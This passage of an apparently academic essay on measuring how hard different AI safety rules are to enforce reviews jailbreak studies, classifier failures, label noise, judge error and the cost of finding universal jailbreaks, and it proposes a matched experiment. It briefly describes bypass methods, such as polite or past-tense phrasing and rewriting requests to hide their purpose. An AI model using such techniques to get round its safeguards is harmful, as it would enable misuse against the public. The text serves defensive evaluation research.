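A developer might hope to avoid ambiguity by forbidding less. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from giving instructions for making a bomb while leaving all their other abilities intact. They counted a reply as a violation only if it added accurate technical detail that was not in the question, went well beyond an encyclopedia's description, and, together with the question, would let a middle-school pupil build a lethal device.

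Every defence they tested failed against at least one attack:

- **Ordinary safety training.** Seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted most known attacks. An automated attacker that rewrote its requests succeeded at most about 2% of the time. But by hand, the researchers found one type of improvised device that every model would discuss, with violations in 20% to 100% of replies.
- **Training on attacks.** Three further versions of GPT-3.5 resisted the automated attacker almost completely, but still gave violating replies about the same device 10% to 60% of the time.
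- **Classifiers.** To stop every successful attack, each of five existing classifiers would also have had to block more than 5% of harmless requests, for at least one kind of attack. The best of them did well until the attackers aimed instructions at the classifier itself.
- **A classifier built for the purpose.** It missed one of 321 known attacks, and volunteers found six more that worked in over 3,000 attempts.

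The models refused direct questions about bombs but answered an essay-style question about the improvised device. This looks like a gap in coverage that ordinary users could also run into, so it may not be a robustness failure at all. It might even be a specification error, if the companies' own policies overlooked the device. However, the researchers tuned the wording for each model, and that tuning may still explain some of the failure.

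The rule was narrow but not clear-cut. Human judges had to decide whether there was enough detail, and at least two had to agree on borderline cases. Wang and colleagues chose a behaviour that a word filter could not catch. They also excluded attacks that only make a model produce a chosen string, because a much less capable model could fail in the same way. The "purple" test counts only failures of that kind. The two experiments therefore measure different kinds of failure, and the result of one cannot be inferred from the other.

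Wang and colleagues call the existing defences "inadequate" in another version of the paper's abstract. This is true by their standard, which counts a single successful attack as a breach. But they did not run the same attacks against a broad policy, so narrowing the rule may still have made violations much rarer without eliminating them.

### How a fuzzy rule can weaken the model

A fuzzy rule adds to the failure rate because people disagree about which replies break it. It may also make the model easier to attack, because the model is trained to fit the inconsistent labels that judges produce when they disagree about borderline cases.

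*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen in a classifier. Suppose all possible inputs fall into 100 equally likely regions. Every input in a region has the same true label, and an attacker can change any input into any other in the same region. The developer has 50,000 training examples, about 500 per region, and 1% of the labels are wrong at random. The chance that a region contains no wrong label is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A classifier that fits every training example therefore makes a mistake in more than 99% of regions, and the attacker can reach that mistake from any input in the region.

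The mistakes can be confined to tiny areas around the mislabelled examples. New inputs seldom fall there, so ordinary users may never notice. The error rate can then be close to zero on ordinary inputs even when it is close to 100% under attack.

In general, with *N* equally likely regions and a share *η* of wrong labels, every region contains a mistake with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of training examples is at least

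(*N* / *η*) × ln(*N* / *δ*)

In the example above, 95% certainty takes about 76,000 examples. Halving the share of wrong labels doubles that number, so cleaner labels delay the problem without preventing it.

Sanyal and colleagues observed the effect in networks that classify handwritten digits. As they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, errors under attack rose sharply, while ordinary errors rose much more slowly. They also randomized 15% of the labels, then trained one network normally and another to resist attacks. The normally trained network fitted every label. The attack-resistant network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But about 9,000 of the 60,000 training digits had random labels, so it must still have fitted most of them.

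Training against attacks can also discard correctly labelled but unusual examples, because they look much like labelling mistakes. On a set of small photographs, the strongest such training lowered accuracy on unaltered test pictures from 95% to 82%, and Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss to these rare cases. A safety rule's exceptions are often rare cases too, such as a legitimate question about growing a pathogen for a vaccine. Training to reduce robustness error might therefore increase generalization error on the exceptions. Cleaning the labels is not enough either, because networks trained on correct labels are also vulnerable to attacks.

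Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove the assumption that the data fall into convenient regions. They prove that, with enough training examples, any classifier that fits randomly wrong labels must have substantial error under attack. Applied directly to the handwritten digits, the theorem would need more than 10^784 examples, but networks show the effect with 50,000. Something about how networks learn must therefore make the problem worse than the theorem requires. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a related result for linear models, where fitting noisy data can cause vulnerability even though the true pattern is robust and ordinary accuracy is good.

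Human labelling mistakes reduce robustness less than random ones do. Paleka and Sanyal used a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 9% of the pictures. A network that fitted those labels was almost as robust as one trained on the correct labels, while the same share of random mistakes reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which are far from most of the others, so small alterations to a typical picture do not bring it close to a mislabelled one.

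Disagreements about an ambiguous safety rule probably also cluster in unusual cases, but that may protect a language model less than it protects an image classifier. An attacker who can only alter an image slightly has to stay close to the original, while one who can rewrite a whole prompt can turn it into a borderline case. The automated attacker in the study by Zaremba and colleagues did much the same by removing the harmful purpose from its requests.

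Disagreement among judges also limits robustness, even if training is perfect. If competent judges split 60 to 40 on an input, no fixed answer can match more than 60% of their verdicts. A classifier that must also give the same answer to every nearby input can match even fewer, because the majority may favour a different answer on some of them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, prove that the limit is less severe if a small share of nearby inputs may receive a different answer. That allowance is reasonable for random variation, but an attacker may need only one such input.

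Most of these results concern classifiers, so they apply most directly to the filters around a language model. If they also hold for the model itself, the terms of the telescoping sum are not independent. Suppose the fuzzy rule in the earlier invented example produces 11 points of specification error and 28 of robustness error. The developer clarifies the rule, relabels the data and retrains, which reduces specification error to zero and robustness error to 20. The repair removes 19 points, although only 11 were attributed to the definition in the original table. The extra 8 points arise because a different rule produces a different model, whereas the effect of changing the order of the steps arises with one fixed model.

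A deliberately broad rule may also make a system harder to attack than an exact one would, if attacks are judged by the intended rule. When designing their own classifier, Wang and colleagues found advantages in having it flag bomb-related content that did not meet every part of their standard. A broader rule puts more distance between the replies it permits and those it is meant to prevent, but it also blocks harmless replies.

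The "purple" experiment could measure part of this interaction in a language model. A tester would swap the preferred and rejected answers in, say, 5% of the training pairs, train the model as before, and run the same search against it. The tester would still judge the model's answers by the original ban on the word. If failures increased more under attack than on plain questions, the difference would be robustness error caused by the bad labels. Swapping pairs at random would probably overstate the harm from real disagreement, so the tester should also try swapping only the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

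## Whether rules of different kinds can be ranked by difficulty

A developer who can't train a model to avoid one word might well conclude that training won't stop it from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Kim and colleagues reason roughly this way about the "purple" experiment. They say it casts "serious doubt" on whether current defences can enforce more complex definitions of bias, toxicity or safety. Rando and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole field. Researchers have tried for a decade to build image classifiers that resist tiny changes to a picture, and the problem remains largely unsolved even though it has an exact definition. If researchers can't make progress on problems of that kind, they argue, "we have little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges" of securing language models.

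In both arguments, difficulty is a single scale with crisp rules at the easy end. Failure on a crisp rule would then predict failure on every harder rule. But if a crisp rule is easier than other rules in some ways and harder in others, failure on it may predict very little about them.

### From a crisp rule to a realistic one

A method that is supposed to enforce whatever rule a developer chooses should be able to enforce the ban on "purple", so failing there refutes the claim that it works for any rule. The method might still enforce a particular realistic rule if that rule has features that help the defender and are missing from a ban on a common word.

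For example, the forbidden output may depend on rare knowledge, and a model can't give instructions it never learned. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training text can keep a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones. It is not yet clear how well this works in practice. A developer couldn't remove every source containing "purple" without discarding a great deal of ordinary writing.

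Rando and colleagues report another reason why realistic rules might be easier. Some researchers argue that harmful outputs are simpler to prevent than a classifier's mistakes because they are wrong for every input. A language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt, whereas an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat.

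Rando and colleagues doubt that rules of different kinds can be ranked by difficulty. A model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Some recent defences monitor the model's internal state for signs that it is about to break a rule, but similar detectors for altered images later failed against new attacks.

The "purple" results also count against the idea, because that ban applies in every context and training and input defences still failed to enforce it. A ban that ignores context is easier to enforce with an output check, which can be run on the reply alone. But few realistic rules ignore context so completely. For example, the steps for growing a pathogen are much the same for a vaccine maker and an attacker, so the reply alone may not show whether it should be allowed.

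Schwinn and colleagues also favour simple rules, mainly because they are easier to measure. They suggest testing whether a model obeys explicit instructions to use slurs, because a program can detect slurs far more easily than it can judge harm in general. They also propose training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that at least one input releases the key, so a search that finds none must be too weak. The "purple" experiment had no such check, so when the search failed against Llama-2-chat with its normal template, the model might have been robust or the search might have been poor.

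Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests can create a false sense of security. Real attackers have to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and some weaknesses appear only in realistic settings. People working with realistic requests found that phrasing a request politely or in the past tense got it past most leading models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A defence that passes a simple test may therefore still fail on a realistic rule, though failing the simple test is good evidence that the defence doesn't work as a general method.

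A precise rule may also be irrelevant to safety. Chouldechova and colleagues use their "hibiscus" rule to show that an exact definition can be "completely detached from reasonable notions of system safety". The same criticism would apply to the "purple" rule if anyone reported its failure rate as a measure of a model's safety. Kim and colleagues use it to test enforcement methods, which doesn't require the rule to matter for safety. But their results can predict how well a method will enforce a rule about weapons only if the two rules are alike in whatever makes enforcement hard, and nobody has shown that they are.

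### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that it make sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that each rate be a good estimate of its own quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If researchers reported two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on the old one, enrolling more patients wouldn't make the comparison fair.

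They found this mistake in a published comparison of two attack methods on a version of Llama 2. The newer method had succeeded on 89% of goals and the older one on 31%. But the newer method sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of those 392 replies. The older method searched for 500 steps and then generated a single reply. If each reply to a prompt has a 1% chance of being a violation, at least one of 392 will be a violation 98% of the time. A fairer comparison would have counted the older method as successful if any of 392 inputs from its search had worked.

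The second condition can fail when the prompts don't test the rule. An earlier study had ranked kinds of banned content by how often attacks succeeded. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, attacks succeeded most often for political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited, at a rate of over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts behind that figure. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had mostly measured how willing the models were to answer permissible questions about politics.

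A test may also assume a rule that the developer never adopted. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some models have no explicit restriction on doing so. A higher failure rate on copyright than on weapons might then reflect what each developer chose to restrict rather than which rule is harder to enforce.

### How a judge can change the order

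Suppose that a model breaks two rules equally often, on 20% of prompts. A program checks the crisp rule without error and reports 20%. The fuzzy rule needs a judge, which catches 90% of violations but also flags 15% of safe replies. It reports

0.90 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 18% + 12% = 30%

The fuzzy rule now looks 50% harder to enforce than the crisp rule. If the crisp rule's true rate were 25%, it would be harder to enforce than the fuzzy rule but would still look easier.

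The correction described earlier recovers the true rate: (30 − 15) / (90 − 15) = 20%. To use it, the tester needs to know the judge's error rates for each rule separately, not just its overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

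Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. Suppose a model never breaks the fuzzy rule. If the judge flags 15% of its safe replies, and the mistakes are independent, ten attempts at a goal will produce at least one apparent success 80% of the time. Even a judge that flags only 2% of safe replies would report success on 87% of goals after 100 attempts. The crisp rule avoids this problem because the program that checks it makes no mistakes. The more attempts a test allows, the more it will exaggerate the difficulty of a fuzzy rule, unless people check the replies the judge flags.

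### How the number of attempts can change the order

Even with perfect judges, the ranking of two rules can reverse as the attacker makes more attempts. Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of breaking rule A on each attempt, whatever the prompt. Its chance of breaking rule B on each attempt is 0.5 for 5% of prompts and zero for the rest. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds.

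| Attempts per prompt | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0% |

Rule B looks 25 times worse than rule A in a test with one attempt. From the 52nd attempt onwards, rule A is worse, and by 1,000 attempts it is more than twelve times worse. Neither column is the better measure of difficulty. If a million customers each sent one such prompt, rule B would fail about 25,000 times and rule A about 1,000 times. A patient attacker with one particular goal would nearly always prefer to face rule A.

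The two rules also need different repairs. Rule B fails on the same 5% of prompts, which the developer could look for and add to the training data. Rule A's failures are spread evenly across prompts, so the developer has no such group to find, and limiting the number of attempts may help more.

Counting the attempts needed to break a rule doesn't settle the order either, because the order depends on the share of prompts the attacker wants to succeed on. To succeed on 2% of prompts, an attacker needs about 20 attempts per prompt against rule A but only one against rule B. To succeed on half of the prompts, the attacker needs about 700 attempts per prompt against rule A, while no number of attempts is enough against rule B.

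Chouldechova and colleagues observed this kind of change in a real model. They drew 49 replies from Llama 2 to each of 100 harmful prompts, under many settings for how randomly it chose words. The average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. Many prompts that had succeeded often now succeeded less, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which made the model more like the one facing rule A.

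Feng and colleagues tried three attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and two of them swapped ranks as the number of attempts rose. By 1,000 attempts, the method that started behind had achieved 93% of goals and the other 75%. Against a small Llama model, the order at 1,000 attempts was reversed, though both methods were close to 100%. They compared attacks on the same goals, but the ranking of two rules under the same attack could also change with the number of attempts.

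*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an automated attacker's success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which it eventually succeeded, for several subjects. Single attempts rarely succeeded in any subject. But the attacker eventually found something that worked in most scenarios involving hacking, influence operations, other harmful content or instructions planted in material the model reads, and in fewer than half of those involving biological and chemical weapons. A reader who saw only the success rate per attempt could easily miss that difference.

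### A profile of errors

A rule therefore has a profile of errors instead of a single difficulty. The profile lists the terms of the telescoping sum, with robustness error measured at several attack budgets. One rule is harder than another only if its error is at least as large on every entry and larger on at least one. This ranking is a *partial order*, which means it leaves some pairs of rules unranked.

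Suppose the bank measures three rules for its chatbot, using the same model and attackers. The middle column repeats the figures from the earlier invented example.

| Error, in percentage points | Never print an account number | Never recommend an investment | Never give tax advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Generalization | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Robustness, 1 attempt | 4 | 3 | 6 |
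| Robustness, 50 attempts | 35 | 28 | 40 |

The tax advice rule is the hardest of the three because it is the worst in every row. The other two can't be ranked, because the investment rule has more specification and generalization error but the account-number rule fails more often under attack. The errors at 50 attempts add up to 41 points for investments and 36 for account numbers, but these totals don't show how much of the error can be removed. An output filter that recognizes account numbers could remove nearly all of the 36, while no filter built on the bank's definition of advice could remove the 11 points of investment error that come from the definition itself.

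Conclusions about crisp rules extend to realistic ones only if the crisp rule is no worse on any type of error. The "purple" rule meets this condition for specification error because it has none. It may not meet it for robustness error, since a search can target a single word more easily than a long, accurate answer. A realistic rule could then have more specification error than the "purple" rule but less robustness error, so neither would be harder overall.

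The tester should also list wrongly permitted and wrongly banned replies separately in the profile, since they can cancel out, and add the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Otherwise the launch version of Fable 5, which blocked almost all biology questions, would make the biology rule look easy to enforce.

Each extra entry makes it less likely that one rule will be worse on all of them, so developers can rank more pairs of rules if they drop the entries that don't matter to them. If the bank locks an account after ten suspicious requests, and attackers can't easily open new accounts, only the first two rows of the table for rules A and B are relevant. Rule B is worse in both, so the bank can rank the two rules, but the ranking might not hold for a company that offers unlimited queries.

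### How long it takes to break current safeguards

Experts at the AI Security Institute measured how long they needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. On the same model, they needed ten minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for biological misuse, 30 times as long.

A rule about biology is fuzzy, as the vaccine example showed, so a fuzzy rule can take much longer to break than related rules. The institute suggests two reasons. The first depends on where the developer spent its money, since some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category of request. The second has to do with the rule itself. Categories with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend, because blocking them disrupts ordinary users less.

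*State of Jailbreaks*, by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025), attributes the gap to dedicated investment. The team's other results support this explanation. The experts needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. The subject was the same, so the rule alone can't explain the fortyfold difference. The experts broke the earlier system's biological safeguards as quickly as they broke the safeguards for other subjects on the model used to compare subjects.

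Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and the institute gives no spread for any of these figures. A different expert, or the same one with better luck, might have needed half as long, which would hardly affect a thirtyfold gap but would matter for smaller ones. The times are also of little use for measuring generalization error. Within a category, the institute found some malicious requests that models answered without any attack, and an average over such requests would mix two kinds of failure.

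On some models, hacking may no longer belong with the ten-minute subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was one result on a different model, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier times.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They built 1,500 fixed attacks by combining known techniques, and in July 2026 ran them on four leading models using 360 harmful requests, split equally among five subjects. An attack counted as universal for a subject if it succeeded on at least 75% of that subject's requests. They then estimated how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find one such attack, either by testing every candidate in full or by trying each on eight requests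 and fully testing only the promising ones.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, thrifty | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | over $14,200 |
| Grok 4.5, wasteful | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thrifty | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasteful | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 | over $14,200 |

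Attacks on biology take the most resources in every row, and attacks on hacking take the second most. The order of the other three subjects varies. For Gemini, attacks on chemical weapons take the fewest resources for the thrifty attacker but only the third fewest for the wasteful one, although the model and the rule are the same.

How the cost is calculated matters even more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on hacking at $24 and calls hacking the model's weakest subject. The table puts the cost at $206, which makes hacking the model's second strongest subject. The lower figure probably comes from dividing total spending by the number of universal attacks found. The table's estimates also include the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, and they discount attacks that are near copies of one another.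 If many variations on one idea work in a subject, the first method will give a much lower cost than the second.

Some of the order does seem stable. An expert chose 500 of the attacks, and the other 1,000 were random combinations. The ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a subject ranked in nearly the same order of weakness under both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both sets drew on the same stock of techniques, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. In the "purple" experiment, fixed and adapted attacks gave very different results.

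The judge may account for part of biology's lead. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels, it missed 33% of real violations in biology and 11% in hacking, so an attack had to do better in biology to earn the same score. If the judge missed a third of the violations from every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the threshold of 75%. Ten of the expert's attacks did pass the threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3, so it was possible to reach.

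Grok 4.5 had no universal attacks in biology, while the expert's attacks did as well as before or better in each of the other four subjects. Biology's place in the difficulty ranking changed from one model to the next, as it did in the institute's figures.

Timm and colleagues also had experts rate half of the requests, and the experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have legitimate uses. Those subjects were among the easiest to attack, but this is only weak evidence that less clear rules are less robust. The models refused almost all of these requests when they came without an attack, so they had little trouble recognizing them as harmful. Developers may instead have put less effort into defending these subjects.

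No universal attack was found in any subject for the two best-defended models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every entry for them would be "over $14,200", so the entries can't be ranked. A test can rank rules only where its attacks succeed, so rankings like these come mostly from weaker systems and may not apply to stronger ones.

### A matched experiment

None of these comparisons varies only the kind of rule. The subjects also differ in what the model knows, how much the developer has invested and how well the judge works. The tests of clear and ambiguous tasks in the previous section had similar problems. A fairer experiment would compare several versions of one rule on a single subject.

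The 2,841 questions from the "purple" experiment would be a convenient start. A tester could train copies of the same model on them, with a different rule for each copy.

| Version | Rule | Final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and crisp | Never output the word "purple" | A program |
| Broad and crisp | Never output any of 40 listed words for purple and its shades | A program |
| Fuzzy | Never convey that something is purple | Five people |

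People would disagree about whether "the colour of lavender" violates the fuzzy rule. That rule also forbids many more replies than the narrow one does, so the tester needs the broad crisp version to tell whether the fuzzy rule failed more often because it was vague or because it covered more.

The tester should use the same number of training examples, the same training method and any filters for all three. Details such as the conversation template and numerical precision should also be the same, because Beyer and colleagues found that they can shift a success rate by many points. The tester should train each version several times with different random seeds.

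Matching the attack budget is harder because two attacks that use equal computation can need very different numbers of finished replies. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one widely used automated search runs the target model 256,000 times for each prompt but needs only one finished reply. Another method, in which a second model rewrites the request, needs up to 60 finished replies but only about 60,000 runs of the two models. The tester should use the same attack on every version and report both the number of model runs and the number of finished replies.

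The attack also has to suit all three rules. A search aimed at one word would give the attacker an advantage on the narrow version. An attacker model that learns only whether each attempt succeeded could work on any of them. During the search, the same language model could judge the attempts for every version, since people can't read thousands of replies as they arrive. Afterwards, the final judges would grade the replies, including a sample of those the language model passed as safe.

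The tester would measure failures on training questions, new questions and attacked questions, allowing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per attacked question. The most informative comparison would use only replies on which all five people agree. If the fuzzy and broad crisp versions had the same robustness error on those replies, vagueness would have made people disagree more about the verdicts without making the model easier to attack. If the fuzzy version had a higher error on them, inconsistent labels had probably weakened the model during training, as they did in the image classifiers.

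The original 285 test questions would be too few, because at failure rates around 30% the tester could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points or more between two versions. Distinguishing 28% from 35%, the difference between two of the bank's rules, would take about 700 questions for each version. Using the same questions for every version should reduce that number somewhat.

Results for a single colour would also be weak evidence about rules in general. The bank could repeat the experiment with a crisp ban on naming any fund from a list and a fuzzy ban on recommending investments. If the fuzzy version were worse on every entry for colours, funds and several other subjects, developers would have a reason to expect the same of a new rule, but if the order changed between subjects, they would have to measure each new rule.
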